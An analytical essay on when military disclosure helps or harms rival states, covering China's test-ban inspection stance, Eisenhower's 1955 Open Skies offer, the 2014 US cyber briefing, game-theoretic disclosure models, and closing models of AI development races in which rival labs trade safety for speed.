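China's worry about inspections suggests that good satellites can sometimes make disclosure more valuable to the country that owns them. A satellite might photograph trucks and drilling at a remote site without revealing what was happening underground. An inspection could settle the question, but only a country with such pictures would know where to ask for one. It could use its surveillance to choose which sites another state had to open.

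China proposed that the members jointly fund satellites to monitor the treaty. It also suggested about 60 ground sensors to detect the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion. Only Pakistan supported the satellites. Most delegations thought them far too expensive and expected to get what they needed from national and commercial satellites. Austria's ambassador, Harald Kreid, opposed both ideas because of the cost, according to the Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Seven Hundred and Thirty-Third Plenary Meeting* (1996). Some experts doubted that the ground sensors could tell a bomb from lightning. The negotiators left both out of the shared system, so countries without satellites would have to depend on what satellite owners chose to show or sell them.

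Fairness to those countries was at most one of China's reasons. Johnson says China resisted inspections because it feared espionage and interference in its sovereign affairs. China also wanted to postpone a sensitive shared network of sensors for the noble gases that can leak from an underground test, though it eventually accepted the sensors.

Sharing the data would not have made all members equally able to use it. The United States wanted the treaty's data centre to process and distribute the readings but do little to interpret them, and very few countries could have analysed so much material themselves. Germany was the first Western ally to oppose the American position publicly, arguing that the centre should filter the data for everyone. The United States accepted a version of this in May 1996.

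Kreid described a compromise that France had suggested on evidence for inspections. If data from the shared system supported a request, the inspection would go ahead unless the treaty's Executive Council voted to stop it. If the request rested on national intelligence alone, the Council would have to vote in favour. Kreid thought this fairer to countries that had no NTM but could face accusations based on them. China had already ruled out such a compromise in September 1995, when it declared it would not accept inspections triggered by NTM data or "any other information", a euphemism that other delegations had used for NTM. The American ambassador, Stephen Ledogar, was just as firm in favour of including NTM. His delegation did not expect the Senate and the intelligence agencies to accept a treaty that left them out.

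On June 28, 1996, the chairman of the talks, Jaap Ramaker of the Netherlands, presented a text that gave the United States most of what it wanted on evidence. Members could use any relevant information, including from NTM, if it was "consistent with generally recognised principles of international law". Negotiators understood this phrase to exclude espionage. Ramaker also stated for the record that verification would rest on objective information and fully respect states' sovereignty.

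China won its concession on the voting rule. Ramaker's text required only a simple majority of the 51-member Council, or 26 votes, to approve an inspection. Sha wanted two thirds, or 34, and warned that China would otherwise be unable to sign. In talks with the Americans he came down to three fifths, and the two sides settled on 30 votes. Under that rule 22 members can block an inspection by withholding their support, compared with 26 under a simple majority. Johnson calls this the only substantive amendment to the June text.

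After the treaty was adopted, Sha still complained that it gave national monitoring data the same standing as international data, according to CAPSS (2026), an Indian research centre. China signed anyway. CISAC's *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a summary of a 1998 account by the Chinese colonel Zou Yunhua, attributes this partly to a belief that the text was the best the negotiators could have achieved. Nobody has yet used the voting rule, because the treaty has not entered into force.

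China has accepted intrusive inspections under other treaties when an international body conducts them under common rules. The State Council Information Office counts 701 inspections in China under the Chemical Weapons Convention by the end of 2024, including 508 at civilian industrial sites. But China doesn't rely on chemical plants to deter an attack, so opening them harms its security less than opening missile bases would.

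The negotiations for that convention also count against the idea that strong states always gain from openness. In 1984 the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", but it retreated when the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev indicated in 1988 that he could agree. In 1991 it proposed a much weaker and slower procedure, to which China gave guarded approval. Some observers think that the original proposal was meant to embarrass Moscow. Johnson also points to the greater involvement of the American defence and intelligence agencies and the chemical industry once an agreement looked possible, and to fears that inspections would let military or commercial rivals spy. Although a strong state has more power to display, it may also have more technology that rivals would want to steal.

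### What ambiguity costs

Ambiguity can lead rivals to plan for the worst, as Lawless warned Congress. Kiselycznyk and Saunders (2010), in *Assessing Chinese Military Transparency*, argued that the lack of official information about China's weapons fuels speculation and exaggerated projections of its future strength. A Chinese strategist might welcome some exaggeration, since a rival that overestimates a force is less likely to attack it. But the rival may also build more weapons in response, a trade-off scholars have studied with formal models.

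China also can't easily keep the United States guessing while reassuring Japan. The Union of Concerned Scientists thought ambiguity might help China against the United States but could seriously damage its relations with its Asian neighbours, some of which have civilian nuclear programmes advanced enough to support a weapons effort. Secrecy hampers debate inside China as well. Kiselycznyk and Saunders found that Chinese academics who discuss their country's nuclear forces invariably cite Western estimates, because their own government publishes none.

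Some of the secrets are also becoming harder to keep. In the summer of 2021 private analysts used commercial satellite images to find two fields of suspected missile silos in China. The Federation of American Scientists found the second, with more than 100 silos under construction. US Strategic Command came close to confirming the discovery on Twitter. Theo Milonopoulos and Erik Lin-Greenberg, two political scientists writing in Good Authority, judged that the command had probably known about the sites long before, and may have kept quiet to protect its sources or to avoid public pressure for a more confrontational policy. If so, the public and many other governments learned a great deal from the images, while the American government learned little.

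China may even have wanted outsiders to see the silos. The nuclear weapons expert James Acton suggested that they could be part of a "shell game" to hide the size of the arsenal and make its missiles harder to target. Observers could count the silos but would not know which ones held missiles, much like the attacker facing 200 shelters. If so, the commercial pictures made it pointless for China to hide the silos' existence but did little to reveal which ones held missiles, the secret that mattered most.

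Liu Gongliang, a physicist who advised China's test-ban negotiators, saw a similar pattern in the history of those talks. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, he observed that as monitoring technology spreads, governments reach a point where disclosure looks more attractive than struggling to protect secrets that are easily exposed. A weak state would therefore disclose large, fixed objects first and the positions of its mobile missiles last, if ever.

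### Does openness grow with strength?

If transparency helps the strong, a state should become more open as its forces improve. Kardon thought in 2010 that this was starting to happen in China. The government had shown 52 new weapons systems at a parade in October 2009, which the defence ministry called an important step towards transparency. It had also publicised a missile defence test the following January. In July 2010 the Chinese newspaper Global Times ran an editorial headlined "Transparent drills add edge to deterrence". Kardon concluded that China now had reason to display some of its capabilities, based on the same reasoning that had once justified secrecy.

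He also recognised that a parade can show that a weapon exists but not that its crew can use it in combat. Some Chinese experts said so themselves. Luo Yuan remarked that China practised transparency through exercises and parades, while the United States did so through wars.

Kardon expected China to become more open as its forces improved, and the record since then is mixed. The 2025 parade displayed more of the nuclear force than ever before. But the Foreign Ministry's 2026 report counts ten white papers on national defence between 1998 and 2019 and mentions none after that, although China's forces and satellites continued to grow. China has become more willing to display its weapons but has not published much more about how many it has. Its officials could reply that China is still far weaker than the United States in nuclear weapons, so it is too early for full openness. That reply fits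 the theory, but it also makes the theory hard to test, because a government can always compare itself with a stronger one.

Kiselycznyk and Saunders tried to make such a test possible by comparing China with its neighbours. They scored China's six defence white papers from 1998 to 2008 and 13 recent papers from elsewhere in the Asia-Pacific region in 19 categories, including doctrine, command structure and budget. Each score showed whether a paper gave no information on a category, listed the relevant facts, described them or analysed them. Two raters scored the papers independently and settled differences by consulting the written criteria.

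China's papers became only modestly more open over the decade. The 2008 paper was about as transparent as those of most Southeast Asian countries and India, but much less so than those of Japan and South Korea. It did fairly well on doctrine and poorly on armaments, force structure and planned purchases, which matches the stated preference for intentions over capabilities. It even left out the total number of PLA personnel, which earlier papers had mentioned.

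The raters did not check whether the information was true, and they ignored everything a government published elsewhere. That exclusion gave Australia low scores in several categories, even though the raters considered its paper remarkably candid. Including other documents would probably have widened the gap between China and its more open neighbours, because several of them, unlike China, publish detailed budgets and force plans separately.

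The comparison fits poorly with the claim that weak states need secrecy. China already had the largest defence budget in the region in 2010, yet Japan and South Korea disclosed more. Taiwan also disclosed more, although it faces a far stronger rival and, by the Chinese argument, should have been among the most secretive. American support may make openness safer for all three. But the type of government also seems to matter, since Indonesia and the Philippines, both democracies, were generally more open than China and the rest of Southeast Asia. Democratic governments probably publish much of this information for their own legislatures and voters, which also makes it available to Chinese analysts.

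## The case that disclosure mainly helps the more open country

How much a country already knows about a rival depends on the rival's openness as well as on satellites. A country with a free press, public budgets and published research reveals a great deal about its forces without any agreement. A closed government can read all of this and publish little in return. Equal disclosure would then give the open country much more new information than it gives the closed one.

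A Brookings article used this argument in March 2016 to defend the 1992 Treaty on Open Skies against critics who thought Russia gained more from it. It replied that American society was much more open than Russia's, so the flights offered valuable opportunities to learn about Russian forces.

In the example with 100 facts, suppose that A is an open country whose budgets, hearings and research papers raise B's knowledge from 40 facts to 90, while A still knows 80 of B's. Full disclosure now gives A 20 new facts and B only 10, so A's balance is

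20 − 10 = +10

instead of −40. The formula is the same as before, *N*(*b* − *a*), but *b* now includes what B can read. The two sides break even when B knows 80 of A's facts.

A would have to publish a lot to reach that point, because B will already have seen some of what it publishes. If the published facts are spread evenly over all 100, A has to publish about 83 of them to raise B's knowledge to 90, and about 67 for the two sides to break even. A would need to publish fewer if they were mostly facts that satellites miss, such as budgets and doctrine.

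### Eisenhower's offer in 1955

The leaders of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France met in Geneva in July 1955, five years before the first successful reconnaissance satellite. What each superpower knew about the other therefore depended more on the other's openness than it did later. On July 21 Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union give each other "a complete blueprint of our military establishments". Each would then let the other photograph its territory from the air and take the pictures home to study. The State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation at the Geneva Conference* records that he presented this as protection against surprise attack and a first step towards wider inspection.

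In a top-secret message, *Telegram From the Secretary of State to the Department of State*, Dulles (1955) reported that American military advisers agreed "we would gain more information than would Soviets". Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, was enthusiastic. Dulles also hoped the offer would counter the Soviet slogan "ban the bomb".

Dulles gave no reasons for the advisers' view, but American intelligence on the Soviet Union was poor. The CIA (1955) told the National Security Council that August that strict security in the communist countries had "steadily reduced overt access to military information", while spying had had only marginal success. American agencies did not know the characteristics of various Soviet missiles, or whether the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme. Beyond what radar might provide, they could not promise specific warning of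 an attack by about 250 aircraft. The Air Force was preparing to float reconnaissance balloons over the Soviet bloc to make up for its lack of photographs, according to a State Department *Editorial Note*.

Soviet analysts could learn much more from published sources than American analysts could. In April 1955 the New Zealand newspaper Press, in *Revelation of U.S. Secrets* (1955), relayed another paper's report that Eisenhower thought the United States was "telling the Russians too much". General Nathan Twining, chief of staff of the US Air Force, visited a Soviet air show in 1956. In *Report From the Chief of Staff of the United States Air Force* (1956), he told Eisenhower that his hosts had given "much less information than is openly available to them" about American air forces. They allowed close inspection only of equipment that was unimportant in modern air combat or that they had reason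 to think the Americans already knew well.

Twining recommended controlling any further exchange of visits so that American knowledge of Soviet air power would catch up with Soviet knowledge of American air power. But he also thought Soviet visitors to the United States would "undoubtedly gain" useful knowledge of air techniques and equipment. If he was right, American publications had left out things that Soviet officers wanted to know. His comparison of the two countries' knowledge also relied on an American impression of what the Soviets knew, so it is weaker evidence than a Soviet assessment would be.

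### Why Moscow refused

Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet party leader, rejected the plan at a buffet immediately after the session. Bohlen (1955), in *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva*, described the reaction as "100 percent negative". Khrushchev argued that the flights would merely confirm the fragmentary information both countries' intelligence services already had, and that the way to reduce tension was to reduce armaments. Eisenhower replied that such knowledge would reassure both sides against surprise attack.

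According to the Congressional Research Service, Moscow dismissed the flights as espionage and believed that the United States had more to gain from them. Bohlen's record supports the point about espionage, but it shows Khrushchev speaking of intelligence gains for both sides, without claiming that the American gain would be larger. In November the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, objected that the plan would "reveal so much it would be frightening rather than reassuring", in the words of a later telegram from Dulles. That is hard to reconcile with Khrushchev's view that the flights would only confirm what was known. Molotov added that Moscow might accept aerial inspection as part of a comprehensive disarmament plan.

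The Soviet suspicion of espionage was reasonable. A task force of American intelligence agencies wrote in August 1955 that Eisenhower's plan would "superimpose on existing means of intelligence collection" a method of direct observation. The task force later recommended compiling a list of the most important intelligence targets for preventing a surprise attack. In these papers, filed in the CIA's *Glossary of Intelligence Terms* (1955), the flights are both a safeguard and a source of intelligence.

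Khrushchev's son Sergei offered another explanation in American Heritage's *The Day We Shot Down the U-2*, writing that his father feared the West might be tempted to attack if it learned how weak the Soviet Union was. This is a son's account written long afterwards, but Llewellyn Thompson, the departing American ambassador in Moscow, had reached a similar view at the time. Another State Department *Editorial Note* quotes him writing in July 1962, about test-ban inspections, that Khrushchev "wants to conceal his relative weakness".

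A wish to hide weakness fits the Chinese argument that weak states need ambiguity. It also fits the argument about openness, because Khrushchev could keep that weakness secret only while his country stayed closed. So the refusal does little to show which argument is right.

The United States then photographed the Soviet Union without permission. The first U-2 spy plane crossed the border on July 4, 1956, and the 24th such mission was shot down on May 1, 1960. Responding to the outcry, Secretary of State Christian Herter complained that the Soviet Union kept its frontiers "tightly closed and rigorously controlled" and had refused Open Skies. A Soviet statement published by Soviet Weekly (1960) answered that such proposals served American intelligence. Eisenhower had offered an exchange, whereas Herter was using the difference in openness to defend spying.

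The U-2 flights, and later the satellites, also reduced what the United States stood to gain from an agreement. The case that the more open country benefits most was strongest in 1955, when the United States had poor means of its own for observing the Soviet Union.

### The cyber briefing of 2014

In 2014 the Pentagon briefed China on American cyber policy without a formal exchange, and China did not reciprocate. The briefing covered the emerging American doctrine for defending against cyberattacks and for using cyber weapons, including against China, Sanger (2014) reported in the New York Times. The Pentagon wanted to calm Chinese worries about plans to more than triple its cyber personnel, to 6,000 by the end of 2016. It also hoped for a similar briefing on the PLA units it suspected of attacking American companies and government networks. On a visit to China that April, Defense Secretary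 Chuck Hagel announced that he had authorised the release to win similar cooperation, according to The Washington Times (2014).

The Jamestown Foundation suggested that Beijing had little to gain because the information was already public. Edward Snowden, a former American intelligence contractor, had leaked the presidential directive on cyber operations, and The Guardian had published it in June 2013. PLA leaders probably saw the briefing as an admission that the doctrine was already available online. On this explanation, China had no reason to share its own secrets in exchange for more briefings.

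The explanation is plausible, but the directive is an awkward example of openness because the American government had meant to keep it secret. China could read it only because someone leaked it and a newspaper was free to print it. The leaked doctrine might also have told Chinese planners little about what American forces could do. Segal, in *What Briefing Chinese Officials on Cyber Really Accomplishes*, expected them to look at those capabilities more than at what American officials said they intended.

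The Jamestown Foundation gave other explanations. PLA cyber units also stole industrial secrets, so describing the units might have exposed the thefts. Snowden's leaks had drawn international criticism to the United States, and China had no interest in drawing it back to its own forces. The few Chinese publications that covered Hagel's appeal for openness called it hypocritical.

The nature of cyber warfare could also explain China's silence. PLA theorists believed that cyber warfare favours the attacker, because attacks can be fast and cheap and are hard to trace. They also thought that American control over much of the internet's core put China in a weak position. That was reason enough to stay silent under the Chinese argument about ambiguity, whatever China had already learned about American plans.

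Habit is a less convincing explanation, despite the PLA's long record of secrecy, because the PLA seems to have been choosing what to show. The Strategist (2014) noted that China let Hagel visit its aircraft carrier that April and later opened its defence ministry's monthly press conference and its military schools to foreign journalists. China still refused to discuss its cyber forces and nuclear missiles.

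China's refusal counts against the simplest version of the satellite argument. A country that expected to learn 60 facts in return for 20 should have been keen to continue. But the refusal fits all the other explanations about equally well. A better test would be for the United States to offer information that was still secret. If China refused that too, the reason could not be that it would learn nothing new.

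The United States might have gained from the briefing even without a reply. The law professor Jack Goldsmith argued in Lawfare that the briefing could help China interpret American cyber operations correctly and so avoid a mistaken escalation. He also wondered why Chinese officials would believe any of it. He could think of no way for a country to prove that it was limiting its cyber operations except "allowing the adversary to live in one's networks".

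### What publications leave out

An open country publishes a great volume of material, but its government still tries to keep the most damaging facts secret. In the example, the 10 facts that B cannot find in public sources are probably among A's most closely guarded. If each of them counts three times as much as an ordinary fact, A's balance falls from +10 to

20 − 10 × 3 = −10

If the 20 hidden facts that A lacks also count three times, A's balance rises to +30. The result therefore depends on how much each side's remaining secrets matter, which counting published pages would not measure.

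The United States kept many secrets in the 1950s. Eisenhower told the National Security Council a week after Geneva that his "complete blueprint" did not include nuclear weapon designs, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955). The United States even prepared its offer of openness in secret. Dulles insisted that nobody in Washington hint that the offer was "premeditated and prearranged", although in June a panel of advisers had called for overflights.

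Some of these secrets were kept from Americans more than from the Soviet Union. On the day of the first U-2 flight, Khrushchev was a guest at the American embassy's Independence Day reception in Moscow. According to his son, Soviet officials had told him about the plane at once, but his host, Ambassador Charles Bohlen, did not suspect it was in the air.

A reader may also doubt what an open country publishes, because newspapers make mistakes and a government can plant false stories. Official confirmation can therefore be valuable even when the fact is already in print, and the count of known and unknown facts leaves out that value.

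Measuring the gains in bits shows how much this could matter. Suppose that each fact is the answer to a yes-or-no question, with both answers equally likely at the start, so that learning an unknown fact is worth one bit. Suppose also that B is only 90% sure of each of the 50 facts it took from public sources. About 0.47 bits of uncertainty then remain on each. If B fully believes A's official disclosure, it gains

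10 + 50 × 0.47 ≈ 33 bits

while A gains 20. B is again the one that learns more. For the two to break even, B would have to be about 97% sure of what it had read. A may have doubts about the 80 facts it thinks it knows, and if so its own gain would be larger too.

The calculation assumes that B trusts an official statement more than a newspaper. Goldsmith recognised that Chinese officers had little reason to do so in 2014. But he also pointed out that Washington might want to tell China about certain red lines while keeping them secret from other adversaries. A private briefing can therefore contain information that is not available in American newspapers.

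## Whether learning more about a rival makes a state better off

In all three arguments, whatever each side learns counts as a gain. That assumption is safe when nobody else will react to what a person learns. A farmer who gets a free and accurate weather forecast can ignore it and plant as he would have anyway, so the forecast can't leave him worse off. But learning more can leave a state with a rival worse off, because the rival may react to what the state has learned.

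### A game in which knowledge hurts

Suppose that B keeps all its missiles in one of two shelters and A does not know which. B moves first and decides whether to build many more missiles. A then decides whether to strike one of the shelters or hold back. If B has built more missiles, a strike can't succeed, so A holds back and both states bear the cost of an arms race. The payoffs are invented:

| B's choice | A's choice | Payoff to A | Payoff to B |
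|---|---|---|---|
| Does not build | Holds back | 3 | 3 |
| Does not build | Strikes the right shelter | 4 | 0 |
| Does not build | Strikes the wrong shelter | 0 | 0 |
| Builds | Holds back | 1 | 1 |

If A does not know where the missiles are, a strike has an even chance of success and is worth 2 on average. Holding back is worth 3, so A holds back. B expects this and does not build, so each state gets 3.

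Suppose that a photograph shows A which shelter holds the missiles. If B doesn't realise this, it still doesn't build more missiles, and A strikes and gets 4. If B does realise it, B expects a strike that would leave it with 0, so it builds more missiles and both states get 1. The photograph therefore raises A's payoff by 1 if A can keep its discovery secret, and lowers it by 2 if it can't.

A would like to promise not to strike, but B has no reason to believe such a promise, because A gains more from a successful strike than from holding back. If a successful strike were worth only 2 to A, B could believe the promise, and A's knowledge would do no harm.

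This matters for disclosure because a state can gather intelligence in secret, whereas B always knows what it has told A and can prepare for whatever A might do with the information.

The harm to A also depends on the two states sharing some interest, in this case avoiding an arms race. In a zero-sum contest, where one side's gain is always the other's loss, A could not lose by learning more, because it could keep using a strategy that guaranteed its old payoff whatever B did. In the missile game, holding back guaranteed A only 1, and A got 3 because B chose not to build.

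What can hurt a state in a zero-sum contest is its rival's learning more. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, use a simple treasure hunt to study advice from AI systems. Two players each search one of two places. If exactly one of them picks the right place, that player gets the whole treasure, and otherwise each gets half. With no information, each expects half. If only one player knows the right place, the other still finds it half the time, so the informed player expects

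½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = ¾

If someone then tells both players where the treasure is, they go back to half each. The player who already knew learns nothing and loses a quarter of the treasure. This example supports the view that disclosure mainly helps the weaker side, and the argument holds because the players have no shared interest to protect.

### Why rivals rarely agree to be watched

Arms races are costly to both sides, so rivals should often prefer an agreement to limit weapons. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains why rivals seldom reach one. In its model, state A monitors state B, which may arm. In each period, A either offers B a settlement of their dispute or takes a costly action, such as an attack, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept the offer. If B accepts, it also decides whether to invest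 in new weapons, and that investment may fail.

If B stays closed, A's chance of detecting the investment depends on A's own intelligence gathering. If B opens up, for example by allowing inspections, A's chance improves, but A may also learn things that would help it in a war or an arms race.

An agreement therefore has to meet two requirements. The first, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement, is that A's chance of catching B cheating must be high enough to deter B. The second, the security requirement, is that A must not learn so much that it would rather attack or outbuild B than keep the agreement.

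Suppose that B would cheat unless A had at least a 70% chance of detecting it, and that A's satellites alone provide a 40% chance. Inspections could raise this chance to any level, but suppose that raising it above 60% would also reveal how to defeat B's forces. Then no level of openness would both deter B from cheating and keep its forces secure. Better satellites could solve the problem by raising A's unaided chance to at least 70%. Inspections designed to reveal less about anything other than cheating could also solve it. In the model, if inspections revealed nothing of military use, the two states could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat.

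Coe and Vaynman test this on arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could reveal cheating. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, and limits on them would have required inspections.

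Britain opposed such inspections. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and that this was acceptable only while other countries did not know. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". The British feared that France would doubt Britain's promise to defend it against Germany if it saw how little Britain had. Their argument is close to the Chinese case for ambiguity, although Britain was an open country with one of the world's largest navies and worried mainly about losing a friend's confidence.

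After the 1991 Gulf War, disclosure endangered Iraq's government itself. The United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, but it was also trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. The security office that concealed the weapons programmes also protected Saddam, so inspecting it would have shown how to reach him. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved that office, his palaces or similar sites. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he still had something to hide, but he had suspended the programmes by 1996.

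In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on inspections for a treaty eliminating their land-based intermediate-range missiles. Washington first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors at its own most sensitive plants. The final treaty gave inspectors much narrower access. At one production plant, inspectors could use a sensor to tell whether a departing missile was of the banned type without learning the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders also concluded that their generals resisted inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military strength, so some of the country's best-kept secrets were apparently of little use to an enemy.

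Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections are more damaging to a closed state than to an open one, because the inspected sites are more likely to contain other secrets, such as corruption or dissent in the armed forces. In an open state, much of this is already public. A closed state may therefore refuse an exchange even when it would learn a lot from it.

Two of the model's assumptions are weak. It assumes that each side knows how much its rival can see and how much that rival fears exposure, but in Coe and Vaynman's own account, Washington badly misjudged Iraq's fears. It also assumes that A's monitoring never produces a false alarm, yet China's objections to American intelligence in the test-ban talks were largely about false alarms.

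### When doubt protects a weak state

Baliga and Sjöström's *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (2008) models the benefits of keeping a rival uncertain. A big power faces a small power that may have acquired weapons of mass destruction. The small power can refuse inspections, and the big power has to decide whether to attack without knowing what the small power has. Baliga and Sjöström conclude that ambiguity can substitute for weapons, so a small power that can maintain it has less reason to acquire them.

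For example, suppose, using invented numbers, that attacking is worth 4 to the big power if the small power is unarmed and −6 if it is armed, and that not attacking is worth 0. The big power attacks only if it thinks the chance that the small power is armed is below 40%. If half of the small powers are armed and they all refuse inspections, none of them faces an attack. If they all had to admit inspectors, the unarmed half would be in danger and would have a strong reason to buy weapons.

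This protection depends on ambiguity, which lasts only if armed states have their own reasons to refuse inspections, such as hiding where their weapons are. Otherwise, armed states might invite inspectors in to prove their strength, and if all of them did, a refusal would show that a state was unarmed. The protection also fails if the big power's suspicion falls below 40%, because refusing inspections then doesn't prevent an attack.

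Some post-war investigators thought that Saddam had resisted inspections to keep Iran guessing, which would make Iraq an example of ambiguity. Coe and Vaynman disagree and attribute the resistance to his fear of being overthrown.

### When a state gains by revealing its strength

A state may also gain by telling its rival how strong it is. Paarporn and Brown (2022), in *Strategically revealing capabilities in General Lotto games*, study this in a contest where two players divide their forces among several battlefields and each wins those where it has sent more. One player, the signaller, has either a large or a small force, and its rival knows only the odds. The signaller decides in advance what it will announce in each case. It always reports a large force truthfully, but it may sometimes claim that a small force is large. The rival hears the announcement and then buys its own forces at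 a fixed price per unit before the contest begins.

Suppose that a large force is 1.2 units and a small one 0.5, the sizes Paarporn and Brown use in an illustration, and that they are equally likely. The battlefields are worth 1 in total and the rival pays 0.5 per unit. Their formulas then give these results:

- If the signaller announces nothing, it wins 46% of the total value on average.
- If it always tells the truth, it wins 68%.
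- If it claims a large force 40% of the time when its force is small, it wins 81%.

In the last case, the rival knows that some of the signaller's announcements are false, but believes them just enough to stay out of the contest. If the signaller lied more often, the rival would fight.

Revealing strength helps a state only if the price of its rival's forces falls within a certain range. In this example, the rival will buy forces whatever it hears if they cost less than about 0.42 per unit, and will not buy them even without an announcement if they cost more than about 0.59. Within that range, the benefit depends on the odds and the price, and disclosure can nearly double what the state would win by staying silent.

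By the same formulas, a signaller with a small force wins 27% at a price of 0.5 if it says nothing and 35% if it admits its weakness. Silence does worse because the uncertain rival buys more forces in case it is facing a strong opponent. At a price of 0.6, the signaller wins everything if it says nothing, because the rival stays out, but only 39% if it admits its weakness. So ambiguity protects a weak state when doubt is enough to keep the rival from competing, but can hurt it when the rival will compete anyway.

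Paarporn and Brown assume that the signaller commits to a policy before it knows whether its force will be large or small, and that the rival knows the policy. A real government would be tempted to claim strength whenever it turned out to be weak. If its rival expected that, it would have no reason to believe the claim. The government would need another way to make its announcement credible, such as letting the rival inspect its weapons.

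### Races in which the winner can cause a disaster

The same information can have different effects when rivals share a danger. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random from between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. It chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

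score = capability − *s*

The team with the highest score wins. Its AI then works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A high μ means differences in capability affect the result more than cutting corners does.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. With *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and with *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

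Armstrong and colleagues compare three information conditions, assuming that each team chooses its best level of safety given what the others will do:

- **No team knows any capability, including its own.** Every team chooses *s* = μ/(*en*), where *n* is the number of teams, or complete safety if this exceeds 1.
- **Each team knows only its own capability.** A team with capability *x* chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to 1. Weak teams take the most risk, but the most capable team still wins.
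- **Every team knows all the capabilities.** The leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. It chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, up to 1. With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.3, for example, the chance of a disaster is 70%.

For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
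| *e* = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, because a team that doesn't know whether it is ahead or behind has less reason to take risks. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to this situation, since they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Secrecy between two governments would not recreate that ignorance, because each would still know a good deal about its own work. The relevant comparison for disclosure is therefore between teams that know only their own capability and teams that know everyone's.

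Disclosure makes the race more dangerous when enmity and μ are both high. If capabilities are secret, only a weak team takes large risks, and it wins only when all the others are weak too, but if capabilities are public, even a very capable leader will take risks when a rival is close behind. As μ rises, two close rivals remain more likely than a field of only weak teams. Disclosure makes the race safer when enmity and μ are both low, as in the second row of the table.

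### Learning that a rival is close, or far behind

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop this assumption and give the weaker performer some chance. In their model of two states, state *i* wins with probability

e^(*mk*ᵢ) / (e^(*mk*ᵢ) + e^(*mk*ⱼ))

Here *e* is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), *k* is a state's capability minus its safety, and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A state that leads by 0.2 in *k* wins about 60% of the time when *m* is 2 and about 98% when *m* is 20.

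In this model, disclosure can make states either more or less likely to skimp on safety. If they discover that they are far apart, neither has much reason to do so, but if they discover that they are close, each may give up safety to get ahead.

The danger from close rivals dominates when the race is highly decisive and enmity is high, because even a tiny advantage then almost guarantees victory. In a less decisive race, cutting corners gains a state too little to be worth the risk, even against a close rival. States that know only their own capability reduce their risk-taking more slowly as decisiveness falls, because a weak state may still gamble to catch up with a rival whose capability it can't see, so disclosure makes the race safer. In one case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with an enmity of 0.9, disclosure starts to make the race safer once decisiveness falls below about 6. When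 decisiveness is close to zero, states choose complete safety whatever they know.

They expect races to be less decisive early on, when nobody is sure what will work, and more decisive near the end. If so, disclosure would be safer early than late, and an agreement that reduced danger when two governments signed it could increase danger later.

The historical examples that Emery-Xu and colleagues give fit their theory unevenly. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were producing missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build its own ICBMs. By 1961, when Washington discovered its mistake, the United States had 40 ICBMs and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented this race. But the United States went on to build more than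 1,000 ICBMs by 1965. If learning that a rival is far behind makes a state relax, American production should have slowed after 1961.

The launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in October 1957 is a better example of the opposite effect. Eisenhower had given speed a low priority in the American satellite programme. He gave it a higher priority after the Soviet Union publicly showed its capability, and the United States launched its own satellite four months after Sputnik.

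Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's tests can cause a disaster too. Each state then takes less care, since its own precautions no longer determine the whole risk. In a shorter account for the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager caution against relying too heavily on any single model, including their own.

### Warnings that speed up a rival

A state or company may reveal more than it means to. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding 2026) models a laboratory that finds evidence of a dangerous capability in its AI. A public warning lets others defend themselves, for example by repairing vulnerable software. But more advanced systems are more likely to have such capabilities, so a rival may infer from the warning that the laboratory is ahead and speed up its own research. Ding's main example is a warning that the AI company Anthropic issued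 in April 2026.

The laboratory's evidence is genuine and the rival believes it. A warning confirms the danger, which makes the rival less willing to rush, but it also suggests that the laboratory has made progress, which makes the rival more willing. If a typical finding of danger is a strong enough sign of progress, the rival speeds up after some or all warnings. An advanced laboratory has a more valuable lead to lose, so it stays silent more often than a less advanced one with the same evidence. The rival knows this, so it infers less progress from a voluntary warning than from a compulsory report.

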